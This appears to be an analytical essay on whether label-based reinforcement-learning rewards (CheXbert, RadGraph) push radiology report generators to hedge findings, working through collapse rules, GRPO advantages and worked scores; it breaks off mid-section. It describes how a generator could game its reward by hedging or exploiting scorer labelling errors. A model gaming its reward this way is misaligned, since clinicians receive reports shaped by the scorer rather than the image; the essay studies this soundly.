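# Do label-based rewards push radiology report generators toward hedged wording?

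## Hedged findings, report generators and what would count as drift

Radiology report generators are computer models that write the report a radiologist would otherwise dictate from a medical image, most often a chest X-ray. Developers first train the model to imitate existing reports. Some then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's reports and training makes high-scoring wording more probable. For chest X-rays, the program often compares the clinical content of the generated report with that of the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same image. If "possible pneumonia" scores well whether or not the radiologist found pneumonia, this training could make the model hedge more often than the image warrants.

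The findings section of a chest X-ray report describes what is visible in the lungs, the heart and the spaces around the lungs, along with any tubes or devices. The impression, which some hospitals call the conclusion, gives the diagnosis or short list of diagnoses that the findings support. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, a review of good reporting practice, McCoubrie (2026) recommends that the impression interpret the findings and not merely repeat them, and warns that it is the only part busy clinicians are guaranteed to read. Report generators differ in which sections they write. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes the findings section from a single frontal image. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one that writes both sections, with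 a passage of reasoning between them. Hedge counts from the two systems would therefore cover different kinds of text.

A hedge is wording that marks a finding as less than certain. Three invented sentences show the range:

- "Left basal opacity, likely atelectasis." (Atelectasis is partial collapse of the lung.)
- "Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe may represent pneumonia."
- "A small left pleural effusion cannot be excluded." (A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall.)

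A clinician who reads "likely atelectasis" will take atelectasis as the working explanation. "May represent pneumonia" makes pneumonia one of several candidates, and "effusion cannot be excluded" means little more than that the image does not rule one out. A sentence that asserts or denies a finding without this kind of wording, such as "no pleural effusion", is a firm statement.

### Why radiologists hedge

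Much of the doubt in radiology reports is real, because different diseases can look similar on an X-ray. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes most reports as a specialist's opinion on the information available at the time, which may be incomplete. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, treat hedging as deliberate communication that the referring doctor needs to weigh the finding properly.

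Radiologists also hedge for reasons that have less to do with the image. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble, a wish to soften bad news and a wish to leave room for reinterpretation alongside diagnostic uncertainty. McCoubrie uses "hedging" only for this sort of evasion, not for an honest expression of doubt. The broader sense, which includes both, is more useful here because the same words serve both purposes, and counting them doesn't show which one the writer had in mind.

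Hedging has drawbacks even when each sentence is defensible. McCoubrie cites evidence that doctors follow a report's recommendations more often when the radiologist states them in absolute terms, and that defensive hedging does not protect the radiologist from liability. Brady writes that referring clinicians regard consistently hedged reports as useless.

When radiologists grade their certainty carefully, the grades are informative. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites two examples, CT scans for appendicitis and MRI staging of prostate cancer, in which radiologists' certainty scores correlated with later pathology findings. Free wording is less precise than these explicit scores. According to *Communication in radiology*, Khorasani and colleagues found poor agreement between radiologists and referring physicians when each ranked 15 terms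 from most to least certain.

Rabaey and colleagues got better agreement from a simpler task. They had four language models compare hedged sentences in pairs and used the results to rank 42 phrases, from "most likely" down to "less likely". Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases, and their individual agreement with the ranking ranged from 66% to 86%. To convert ranks into probabilities, two radiologists estimated values for the end points, about 0.84 for "most likely" and 0.17 for "less likely". On that scale, the average hedged finding had a probability of 0.46. The scale depends on only two radiologists' estimates, but the result suggests that a hedged finding should not be read as a positive one.

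### How common hedges are in radiologists' own reports

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of more than 370,000 chest X-ray images with their free-text reports, and much of the work on report generators uses it for training and testing. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a count of its hedges. They searched 276,778 reports, about 13.3 million words, for 35 hedging terms and found 155,542 instances, which is 0.56 per report, or roughly 12 per thousand words. Three terms, "likely" (33,645), "may" (23,009) and "appears" (19,243), made up 48.8% of the total, and the ten most common made up 84%.

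The number of reports is slightly uncertain. The paper's data summary lists 227,835 MIMIC-CXR training samples and 3,858 test samples, which together fall well short of 276,778. Dividing by 227,835 instead would give an average of 0.68 per report, which makes little difference.

More seriously, a word search ignores what each word applies to. It counts "may consider a follow-up CT" as a hedge, although the phrase doesn't cast doubt on any finding. It also can't sensibly include "or", because "no effusion or pneumothorax" firmly rules out both findings. (A pneumothorax is air in the space around the lung.) Yet "or" was the most common hedge when Rabaey and colleagues looked at hedges finding by finding.

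They used 1,473 MIMIC-CXR reports in which annotators had marked each of 14,049 findings as definitive or tentative. About 15% of the findings (2,066) were tentative, an average of 1.4 per report. This average is higher than Chen and colleagues' 0.56 partly because a single "may" can cast doubt on several findings at once.

Hedging also varies greatly between findings, which the average does not show. The table gives the hedged share of all mentions, as Rabaey and colleagues report it, and the hedge rate, which is the share of non-negated mentions that are hedged. The hedge rates are calculated from their counts, on the assumption that every tentative mention is non-negated.

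| Finding | Mentions | Hedged share of all mentions | Hedge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 439 | 48.7% | 87% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 483 | 15.9% | 46% |
| Atelectasis | 674 | 37.8% | 38% |
| Pleural effusion | 1,351 | 13.8% | 27% |
| Pneumothorax | 908 | 1.2% | 20% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 320 | 2.2% | 2% |

Radiologists in this sample stated pneumonia firmly only 32 times, while they hedged it 214 times and denied it 193 times. A generator that hedges most of the pneumonias it reports is therefore writing as radiologists do, and that hedging is not by itself evidence of drift.

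### Two stages of training

The imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives an image and the opening words of its reference report, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Gundersen and colleagues write the training loss as the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the radiologist's words, so reducing the loss makes those words more probable. If radiologists write "may represent pneumonia" for half the images of a certain kind and "pneumonia" for the other half, the loss is lowest when the model gives each wording about half the probability. SFT therefore copies the radiologists' hedging habits along with the rest of their wording, and the loss weights all words equally, whether or not they matter clinically.

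Reinforcement learning scores the whole report. To compute a label-based reward, a program extracts labels, entities or entailment judgements from the generated report and compares them with the reference. The labels usually come from CheXbert, a text classifier that has an "uncertain" class beside "positive", "negative" and "not mentioned". RadGraph extracts entities, which are anatomical sites and observations. An entailment model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Developers often mix such scores with others. Gundersen and colleagues' reward is RadCliQ, which combines CheXbert and RadGraph comparisons with measures of textual similarity. Chen and colleagues combine a CheXbert-style accuracy score with separate rewards for format, coherent reasoning and looking at the right region of the image.

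To learn from a score, the method needs a baseline that separates good reports from bad ones. Self-critical sequence training, an earlier method, uses the score of a report that the model writes by taking the most probable word at every step. The model also writes a report by random sampling. Training makes the sampled report's wording more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below.

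Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both teams use, replaces that single comparison with a group. The model samples several reports for the same image, eight in Gundersen and colleagues' work and four in Chen and colleagues', and each report's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four reports on one image score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the best report has an advantage of about +1.4, the worst −1.4, and the middle two zero. These advantages depend only on differences within the group. The update raises the probability of every word in the best report and lowers that of every word in the worst, though a cap limits the size of each update. If the best report has "possible pneumonia" where the worst has "no pneumonia", the word "possible" gains probability,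 whatever caused the gap in scores.

A KL penalty limits this process. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier version, normally the model after SFT, and training subtracts a multiple of it from the objective. The multiplier was 0.01 for Gundersen and colleagues and 0.04 for Chen and colleagues. Raising a hedge's probability from 30% to 60% at a given point in a sentence adds about 0.19 to the divergence, while raising it from 1% to 60% adds about 2.1, eleven times as much. The penalty therefore does less to stop the model from overusing hedges that radiologists already use often.

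### The hypothesis, and a definition

The hypothesis is that label-based rewards give a hedge a better average score than a firm statement when the model is unsure, and that reinforcement learning then spreads hedges to cases that don't warrant them. Either part could be wrong, since the scoring rules might not favour hedges or might favour them too weakly to change the wording.

Hedging drift is an increase in hedging that is caused by reward training and not justified by weaker evidence in the images.

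The rise in hedging is the change from the model just before reinforcement learning to the same model just after, given the same images and text-generation settings. A finding counts towards the rise if both versions mention it for the same image, and the earlier version makes a firm statement about it while the later one hedges. Both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" count if they become "possible pneumonia".

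Showing that the reward caused a shift toward hedging requires a control, because further training can change wording for other reasons, such as a new prompt or a different mix of images. The cleanest control is a second copy of the model, trained the same way but with a reward that gives hedges no advantage.

The condition about evidence is the subtlest, because the earlier and later models describe the same images, so the evidence cannot have weakened. The hedging has improved if the new hedges are on faint or ambiguous findings that the earlier model stated too confidently, but it has drifted if they appear just as often on a large, obvious effusion.

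### What looks like drift and is not

The most benign explanation for hedged wording is that the generator is imitating hedged references. A generator that writes "may represent pneumonia" where the radiologist wrote the same has learned its task. If the SFT model hedged less than its references, the reward could increase the hedge rate during reinforcement learning by bringing the model closer to them. A higher hedge rate should raise suspicion only if it exceeds the radiologists' rate for the same findings on the same images.

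It is harder to rule out that the hedging reflects real uncertainty, because a generator may have less information than the radiologist did. McCoubrie notes that a clear clinical history lets radiologists hedge less or not at all. For a model given one frontal image and no history, "possible pneumonia" might be the right wording even where the radiologist, who knew about the fever and cough, wrote "pneumonia". Hedging should then be judged by how often the hedged findings turn out to be present, not by whether it matches the reference report.

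SFT can itself introduce hedging, so only the hedging added after SFT counts as drift. For one of their SFT stages, Chen and colleagues had a language model write hedges into the training text, and their model already overused several of these hedges before reward training began. Anyone who compared only the final model with the radiologists would have attributed all of the overuse to the reward.

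A narrower vocabulary can also be mistaken for drift. Radiologists express doubt in dozens of phrases, and a trained model may use only two or three. "Suggestive of" could then appear three times as often while "likely" and "may" became rarer, with no more findings hedged than before. This makes reports monotonous and may blur differences in degree of doubt that a clinician would want to see, but it counts as drift only if the share of hedged findings rises.

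The composition effect is a matter of arithmetic. Let *s* be a finding's share of all non-negated mentions and *h* its hedge rate. The overall hedge rate is the sum of *s* × *h* over all findings, and when training changes *s* to *s′* and *h* to *h′*, the overall rate changes by

Σ *s* (*h′* − *h*) + Σ (*s′* − *s*) *h′*.

The sum containing (*h′* − *h*) measures rewording of the same findings. The sum containing (*s′* − *s*) measures the composition effect, which is a change in which findings the model mentions. The rates in the table above show how large this effect can be. A generator might mention only cardiomegaly, which it hedges 2% of the time, and pneumonia, which it hedges 87% of the time. If 20% of its mentions concern pneumonia, its overall hedge rate is 19%. If training raises that share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 36%, even though the model still hedges each finding at the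 same rate.

Counting each finding separately removes most of the composition effect but not all of it, since a model might begin to mention fainter pneumonias than it used to. The definition therefore compares the same finding on the same image. If a model used to omit pneumonia from its report on an image and now writes "possible pneumonia", that also counts as a change in composition. The reward may well have caused it, and it may matter to the patient, but the remedy would differ because the model is not hedging a finding it used to state firmly.

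### Three hard cases

Most readers would take "the heart appears enlarged" as a plain statement that the heart is large, and radiologists also write that the lungs "appear clear" mostly out of habit. Yet Brady lists "appears" among the words that reduce a report's certainty, and Chen and colleagues count it as one of their 35 hedging terms. It makes up 12% of all the hedges counted in MIMIC-CXR, so including it affects the totals. It therefore makes sense to count "appears" separately and to accept a claim of drift only if the rise in hedging remains without it.

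"Opacity, which could be atelectasis or pneumonia" contains one observation and two candidate diagnoses. The opacity is stated firmly because the radiologist saw it, but both diagnoses are hedged. Two of the three mentions therefore carry a hedge, although a word search finds only "could". *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients* describes setting pneumonia against another diagnosis as a way radiologists express doubt, so frequent that the software needed a separate "pneumonia versus" query. If a model used to write "opacity, pneumonia" and now offers both diagnoses, the change to pneumonia is a rewording and counts towards drift. The atelectasis is a new mention, so it counts as a change in composition instead. A label-based reward may treat the two diagnoses in yet another way, because the sentence now involves two labels.

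"No definite effusion" is a hedged denial, because it leans towards absence but leaves a small effusion possible. Radiologists often use such phrases, at least when reporting on other parts of the body. In a count of uncertainty terms in lumbar spine reports (*Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?*), the group containing "no definite", "no significant" and "no obvious" was the second largest, with 96 occurrences. The hedge rate covers only non-negated mentions, so it leaves out hedged denials. A model could turn every "no effusion" into "no definite effusion" without changing its hedge rate. This would still be drift under the definition above, since a firm statement has become a hedged one, so a study that relies on the hedge rate needs a separate tally of hedged denials.

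## How CheXbert rewards score a hedged finding

CheXbert reduces a report to 14 labels, and a reward computed from those labels ignores everything else about the wording. The reward for "possible pneumonia" therefore depends on the label CheXbert gives it, which is usually "uncertain", and on how the scoring program treats uncertain labels. Developers choose that treatment, and small changes to it reverse the incentive. If uncertain counts as positive, "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" receive the same reward. Under some other rules, hedging is the safer choice.

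### Where the uncertain class came from

The class is older than CheXbert. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a rule-based program that labelled 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital using the radiologists' reports. The program's fourteen labels cover twelve kinds of abnormality, support devices such as catheters and pacemakers, and "No Finding" for reports without any abnormality.

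The program looks for mentions of each observation in the impression and checks each mention against rules for uncertainty, then negation, then uncertainty again. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A negation rule for "exclude" would mark the pneumothorax as negative if an uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude" were not applied first.

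The program then combines all mentions of an observation into one label for the report. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if the report only denies the observation. Observations the report never mentions stay blank. A hedge therefore changes an observation's label only if the report doesn't also state the finding firmly. Hedging also affects "No Finding", which is positive only when no abnormality is positive or uncertain, so a single "possible pneumonia" removes that label from an otherwise normal report.

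For some findings, the uncertain class is larger than the positive one. Irvin and colleagues counted 15,658 studies with uncertain pneumonia and 4,576 with positive pneumonia, and 23,976 with uncertain consolidation and 12,730 with positive consolidation. Pneumothorax was more often positive (17,313 studies) than uncertain (2,663). Rabaey and colleagues' sample from MIMIC-CXR shows a similar contrast between pneumonia and pneumothorax, so the pattern is not limited to one hospital.

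The uncertain label covers more than hedges. Irvin and colleagues also used it for ambiguous sentences such as "heart size is stable", which leaves open whether the heart was enlarged to begin with. The label also doesn't distinguish degrees of uncertainty. "Likely atelectasis" and "atelectasis cannot be excluded" both receive it, so a reward based on these labels does not train a generator to use the more accurate of the two.

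*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaced the rules with a neural network, starting from a version of the language model BERT already trained on medical abstracts and clinical notes. The network turns a report into a vector, or list of numbers, and 14 small classifiers each convert that vector into a label. Thirteen can output blank, positive, negative or uncertain, while the one for "No Finding" can output only blank or positive. Smit and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce the rule-based program's labels on about 190,000 Stanford reports. They then refined it on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand, along with copies reworded by machine translation into German and back. CheXbert thus kept the older program's categories, including the mix of cases labelled "uncertain".

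### From labels to a reward

The usual way to compare two sets of labels is the F1 score. A finding that is positive in both reports is a hit, or true positive (TP). One that is positive only in the generated report is a false alarm, or false positive (FP), and one that is positive only in the reference is a miss, or false negative (FN). The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

It runs from 0 to 1, and findings absent from both reports have no effect on it.

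*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CheXbert labels in the reward for its model, ARIVE. The model inspects the chest X-ray region by region, writes an interpretation of each, and then composes the findings section. After SFT, the team trained it with GRPO, sampling five responses per case. The reward combines four scores: one for locating the right anatomical regions, one for the CheXbert-style labels of the reasoning text, one for the CheXbert labels of the final report, and one based on RadGraph. They standardised each score within the group of five and averaged the four, so the CheXbert score of the final report makes up a quarter of the training signal.

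That score is an F1 in which rare findings count for more. Let *q* be a finding's share of all positive labels in the training data. Its weight *v* is

*v* = *q*^(−0.5) / (the mean of *q*^(−0.5) over the 14 observations),

and each hit, false alarm or miss adds *v* to its total instead of 1. Huang and colleagues publish the label counts, from which the weights follow. Pneumonia, with 14,808 positive labels in MIMIC-CXR training data, has a weight of almost exactly 1.00. Atelectasis (44,209) has 0.58, pleural effusion (37,209) has 0.63 and pneumothorax (5,508) has 1.64.

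Suppose the radiologist reports an effusion and atelectasis and adds "may represent pneumonia". A generator gets the effusion and atelectasis right, for a weighted total of 1.21 hits, and can then omit the pneumonia, write "pneumonia" or write "possible pneumonia". If the scoring program counts uncertain findings as positive, omitting it is a miss and the score is 2.42 / (2.42 + 1.00) = 0.71, while either wording scores 1. If the program counts uncertain findings as negative, it treats the reference as having no pneumonia, so writing "pneumonia" scores 0.71, while writing "possible pneumonia" or omitting it scores 1.

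### Which rule do actual rewards use?

Huang and colleagues do not state which collapse rule their reward uses. Their formulas for hits, false alarms and misses contain only the values 1 and 0, so the program must convert uncertain labels before applying the formulas. If it instead kept CheXbert's separate code for uncertain, a hedged finding would not count as a hit, a false alarm or a miss, and the reward would in effect ignore it.

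Two details suggest that the team counted uncertain labels as positive. First, they did so when they tested the separate classifier that labels ARIVE's reasoning text. Second, 14,808 of the 159,416 training samples (about 9%) have positive pneumonia labels, whereas at most about 2% of the reports in Rabaey and colleagues' sample stated pneumonia firmly. A rate of 9% would be hard to reach without counting hedged pneumonias. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two samples differ and the counts for other findings are weaker evidence.

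RadEval, a Python package for evaluating generated radiology reports, counts an uncertain finding as positive when it computes its CheXbert score. The labeling function in its *f1chexbert.py* file has two modes. The default mode, "rrg" (radiology report generation), converts CheXbert's classes 1 and 3 to 1 and everything else to 0. Class 3 is "uncertain", because the other mode converts it to −1, which CheXbert's documentation uses for uncertain. The evaluator applies the default mode to both the generated report and the reference. Denials and omissions both become 0, so "no pneumonia" is scored the same as not mentioning pneumonia.

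In a comment, the developer describes the file as a drop-in replacement for an earlier *f1chexbert.py* and says the evaluator's logic is unchanged. The earlier f1chexbert package therefore probably used the same rule, but the comment is weaker evidence than the original code would be.

The file is meant for evaluation, and a developer could choose another rule for training. But RadEval's package page advertises ready-made GRPO reward functions for its metrics that suit reinforcement learning, so a convention chosen for evaluation can easily carry over into training.

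Reinforcement learning needs a score for each report, which an F1 over a whole test set does not provide. Huang and colleagues compute a separate F1 for every report. The only per-report score in RadEval's file is stricter. It is 1 if the labels for cardiomegaly, edema (fluid in the lung tissue), consolidation, atelectasis and pleural effusion all match the reference, and 0 otherwise. Pneumonia is not among these labels, so a reward built on that score would not depend on how a generator words pneumonia or whether it mentions it.

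CheXbert can also be used to score a report without labels. RadEval's file has a function that returns the network's vector for a report, and the score can be the similarity between two reports' vectors. This score involves no collapse rule. The vectors for "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" must differ somewhat, because the classifiers use only the vector to distinguish positive from uncertain. A hedged finding would therefore usually score best against a hedged reference, but the size of the difference would have to be measured.

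### What each rule pays

The table lists the four collapse rules. "Firm" means the generated report asserts the finding without a hedge. Denying a finding without a hedge has the same effect as omitting it under all four rules. "Ignored" means the program drops a finding from the count if it is uncertain in either report. "Own class" means positive and uncertain are separate targets, so confusing them produces a false alarm for one and a miss for the other.

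| Collapse rule | Generated report | Reference positive | Reference negative | Reference uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain as positive | Firm | Hit | False alarm | Hit |
| | Hedged | Hit | False alarm | Hit |
| | Omitted | Miss | No effect | Miss |
| Uncertain as negative | Firm | Hit | False alarm | False alarm |
| | Hedged | Miss | No effect | No effect |
| | Omitted | Miss | No effect | No effect |
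| Uncertain ignored | Firm | Hit | False alarm | No effect |
| | Hedged | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| | Omitted | Miss | No effect | No effect |
| Uncertain as its own class | Firm | Hit | False alarm | False alarm and miss |
| | Hedged | False alarm and miss | False alarm | Hit |
| | Omitted | Miss | No effect | Miss |

When the reward counts **uncertain as positive**, the rows for firm and hedged wording are identical. A hedged finding earns full credit if the radiologist reported it and counts as a full false positive if the radiologist did not. A generator therefore can't use "possible pneumonia" to earn credit without risking the full penalty. If two reports in a GRPO group differ only in the word "possible", the CheXbert score gives them the same advantage.

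The score doesn't discourage hedging either, so it won't counteract anything else in training that pushes the model toward hedges. It can also raise the number of hedges indirectly, by changing which findings the model mentions. F1 rewards mentioning a finding once it is probable enough, and a model that learns to mention more doubtful findings will hedge many of them, as it learned to do in SFT.

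When uncertain labels count as negative, a hedge gets the same reward as omitting the finding. It adds no hit when the finding is present and no false alarm when it is absent. This discourages hedging for findings that radiologists usually state firmly, but encourages it for pneumonia. A generator that wrote a firm "pneumonia" for every non-negated pneumonia in Rabaey and colleagues' sample would get 32 hits and 214 false alarms, because the radiologists hedged the rest. Training would move it away from the firm wording. Since a hedge and an omission get the same reward, the KL penalty would help determine which one replaces it. After SFT on radiologists' reports, the hedge is a likely replacement.

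Ignoring uncertain labels gives the clearest incentive to hedge, because a hedge removes the finding from the score. For example, a report with two hits and two errors, each with a weight of 1, has an F1 of 4/6, or 0.67, before its one remaining doubtful finding is scored. The reference either contains that finding as a positive or does not contain it.

- Stating the finding firmly gives 0.75 if the reference contains it and 0.57 if not.
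- Leaving it out gives 0.57 if the reference contains it and 0.67 if not.
- Hedging gives 0.67 in both cases.

Hedging a finding never scores lower than omitting it. Stating the finding firmly scores higher on average than hedging only if the probability that it is in the reference exceeds 0.53. If the rest of the report is already perfect, a correct firm statement can't raise the score above 1 and a wrong one lowers it, so hedging scores at least as well at any probability. A generator trained on this reward would have reason to hedge nearly every finding it was unsure of, including those it would otherwise have left out.

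When the reward treats "uncertain" as its own class, a hedge scores if the radiologist hedged too. This removes the incentive to hedge a finding that radiologists would state firmly, but it rewards choosing the most likely label rather than matching how often radiologists hedge. Suppose a generator can tell from the image that the radiologist will mention pneumonia, but not whether they will hedge. Radiologists hedge 87% of their non-negated pneumonias, so the generator scores best by hedging all of them. They hedge atelectasis 38% of the time, so it scores best by hedging none. SFT would have reproduced both percentages. The reward pushes each finding toward its more common wording, so hedging would rise for pneumonia and fall for the other five findings in the earlier table. This effect weakens as the generator gets better at predicting the radiologist's choice from the image.

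The table leaves out a penalty that comes from the "No Finding" label. Suppose the reference is entirely normal, so that "No Finding" is its only positive label. A generated report that is normal except for "possible pneumonia" loses that label, if CheXbert follows the convention on which Smit and colleagues trained it. The report then has no true positives, and its F1 falls from 1 to 0 under all four rules. A reward that counts "No Finding", as Huang and colleagues' does, therefore heavily penalizes a single hedge on a normal image, even where the rule for the pneumonia label itself would not.

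None of these rules is clearly the correct one. Irvin and colleagues compared similar options for a different purpose, training classifiers to detect findings directly in the image. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as positive gave 0.858 and counting them as negative gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting them as negative did better, with 0.932 against 0.899. Cardiomegaly did best, at 0.854, when uncertain was a class of its own. The test covered only 200 patients and the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences may be partly chance. If they are real, atelectasis is usually present when a report hedges about it, but consolidation often is not, and using a single collapse rule for all findings misrepresents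 some of them.

### Partial credit

A developer who dislikes all four rules might decide that an uncertain label lies halfway between positive and negative and deserves something in between. Suppose a firm mention pays 1 if the finding is present and −1 if it is absent, a hedged mention pays 0.5 or −0.2, and an omission pays 0. The figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way for others. If the model's probability for the finding is *p*, the average payoffs are

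- firm: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- hedged: 0.5*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.7*p* − 0.2
- omitted: 0.

A hedge scores higher than an omission when 0.7*p* exceeds 0.2, so when *p* is above about 0.29. It scores higher than a firm mention when 0.7*p* − 0.2 exceeds 2*p* − 1, so when *p* is below about 0.62. Between those two values, the hedge scores highest. At 0.46, the average probability of a hedged finding on Rabaey and colleagues' scale, a hedge scores 0.12 and a firm mention scores −0.08.

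This range exists because the hedge is lopsided. Compared with a firm mention, it keeps half of the gain but only a fifth of the loss. If it paid 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, it would never be the single best choice: above a probability of 0.5 the firm mention would pay more, and below 0.5 the omission would. More generally, let a hedge pay *a* when right and −*b* when wrong, with both amounts smaller than 1. It is the best choice for some range of probabilities exactly when *a* is greater than *b*, and the range is

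*b* / (*a* + *b*) < *p* < (1 − *b*) / (2 − *a* − *b*).

If a wrong hedge did not lower the reward, the range would run from 0 to 0.67, and the reward would encourage the model to mention every finding with any chance of being present.

A reward that favors hedging on uncertain findings does not necessarily push a generator to hedge more than radiologists do. A model that hedges at a probability of 0.46 and writes firmly at 0.9 is doing what a careful radiologist does. The reward in the example can even reduce hedging at high probabilities. At 0.84, the value of "most likely" on the same scale, a firm mention scores 0.68 and a hedge scores 0.39, so a generator trained on this reward would drop "most likely" and assert the finding. Wording would drift toward hedging if the reward favored hedges over a much wider range of probabilities than the one in which radiologists hedge, or if the model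 were so underconfident that it gave a large, obvious effusion a probability of 0.6.

### CheXbert's errors on uncertain wording

All of these rewards depend on CheXbert labelling the hedge correctly. Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists had labelled. It reached an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rule-based program and 0.805 for a radiologist whose labels they scored against a colleague's. These figures average performance on positive, negative and uncertain labels, weighted by how common each is, so CheXbert could score well overall and still detect uncertain labels poorly.

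In a separate, more informative comparison, CheXbert labelled 46 more uncertain findings correctly than the rule-based program and three fewer than the radiologist. It was therefore about as reliable as a second human reader on uncertain wording, although these differences in counts do not give an error rate.

Irvin and colleagues tested how well the rule-based program detected uncertainty in 1,000 Stanford reports. Its F1 was 0.936 for atelectasis, 0.817 for pneumonia, 0.707 for pleural effusion and only 0.286 for lung opacity. Pooled over all observations, the program scored lower on uncertainty (0.848) than on negation (0.952). CheXbert was trained on the program's output before it was trained on any labels from radiologists.

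In examples from Smit and colleagues, the rule-based program missed the uncertainty in "cannot be entirely excluded" because it had no rule for that phrase. A version of the network trained only on the program's labels caught the uncertainty, but it wrongly marked edema as uncertain in "consistent with acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", probably because of the "and/or". Both the program and this version labelled the opacities uncertain in "opacities, which given the clinical history are suspicious for aspiration", although only their cause was in doubt. The final CheXbert correctly labelled the opacity positive.

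The effect of these errors again depends on the collapse rule. If uncertain counts as positive, confusing the two classes does not change the reward. Under partial credit or a separate uncertain class, every confusion affects the reward, and a model could score higher by learning which phrases CheXbert tends to put in the class with the larger reward.

CheXbert also assigns uncertain labels to some sentences that contain no hedge. For "mediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged in appearance", it marks an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central structures of the chest) as uncertain. Smit and colleagues consider this label correct because "unchanged" leaves open whether the contours were normal before. RadEval's default mode, however, converts the label to positive, so the sentence counts as reporting enlargement. A generator could therefore gain or lose credit for writing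 "unchanged", even though it neither hedged nor reported an abnormality.

When uncertain counts as positive, the error that would matter most is CheXbert labelling a hedged finding negative or blank. A generator could then mention a doubtful finding without risking a false positive, though it would earn no credit if the finding were present. CheXbert could also make the opposite error by labelling a hedged denial, such as "no definite effusion", uncertain. The phrase would then be scored as if it reported an effusion, and training would favour the firm "no effusion" on images where the radiologist saw none. Anyone with CheXbert can check for both errors by rewording one finding in many ways and comparing the labels.

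## How RadGraph and entailment rewards score a hedged finding

CheXbert assigns one label per finding to a whole report. RadGraph rewards compare individual words, and entailment rewards compare sentences or extracted facts, so a generator that hedges can lose only part of the credit for a finding. Under RadGraph rewards, hedging is the best choice only when the radiologist is likely to have hedged too. An entailment reward can favor hedging in many more cases, because a hedged sentence is harder to contradict.

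### What RadGraph extracts

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) designed RadGraph to capture more of a report than 14 labels can. Radiologists marked up 500 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand, and the team trained a neural network to do the same. It identifies two kinds of entity, each a word or a few adjacent words. Anatomy entities name body parts, and observation entities cover diseases, visible features and the words that describe them, such as "small" or "increased". The network also labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent.

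Each relation links two entities. "Modify" links a descriptive word to the entity it describes, "located at" links an observation to anatomy, and "suggestive of" links one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it. In "small left pleural effusion", "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural".

Jain and colleagues ran the network on 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports. It labelled 273,301 observations uncertain, which is 1.24 per report and about 8% of all observations. The total includes denied findings and counts descriptive words as separate observations, so this percentage is not the share of findings that are hedged.

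### Three versions of the reward

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, turned these graphs into a training score. They convert the generated report and the reference into two sets of items and compute the F1 between the sets. Their three versions differ in what an item contains:

- The simplest pairs an entity's text with its label, as in ("effusion", present).
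- The second also records whether any relation starts from the entity, as in ("effusion", present, yes).
- The strictest records the relation's type and the entity it points to, as in ("effusion", present, located at "pleural").

The second version produced the best generator on most measures. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that the strictest version is too demanding, since only 20% of the relations its generator wrote were correct in both type and target. All three versions require the label to match, so an effusion labeled uncertain never matches one labeled present.

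### A hedged effusion, word by word

This example compares the reference "small left pleural effusion" with the candidate "possible small left pleural effusion". The labels below are illustrative and do not come from running RadGraph on these phrases. They are based on two examples of RadGraph output in a paper by Delbrouck and colleagues. In "small right pleural effusion", RadGraph labels "small" and "effusion" as present and "right" and "pleural" as anatomy. In a sentence saying that "supervening pneumonia" would have to be considered, it labels "supervening" and "pneumonia" as uncertain and does not label the hedging words.

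| Entity | In the reference | In the hedged candidate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | Observation, present | Observation, uncertain | No |
| left | Anatomy | Anatomy | Yes |
| pleural | Anatomy | Anatomy | Yes |
| effusion | Observation, present | Observation, uncertain | No |

The candidate and the reference each have four entities, and two appear in both with the same label, so precision, recall and entity F1 are all 0.5. The hedged candidate loses credit for the observation and the word describing it, but keeps credit for the anatomy. If RadGraph still labeled "small" as present, the score would be 0.75.

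The stricter versions also give 0.5. The hedge doesn't change which words are linked, so "left" still modifies "pleural" and matches. "Small" and "effusion" don't match, whatever their relations, because their labels differ.

Other candidates show how severe this is:

- "Left pleural effusion" scores 0.86, because it only lacks "small".
- "No left pleural effusion" scores 0.57.
- Leaving the effusion out scores 0.

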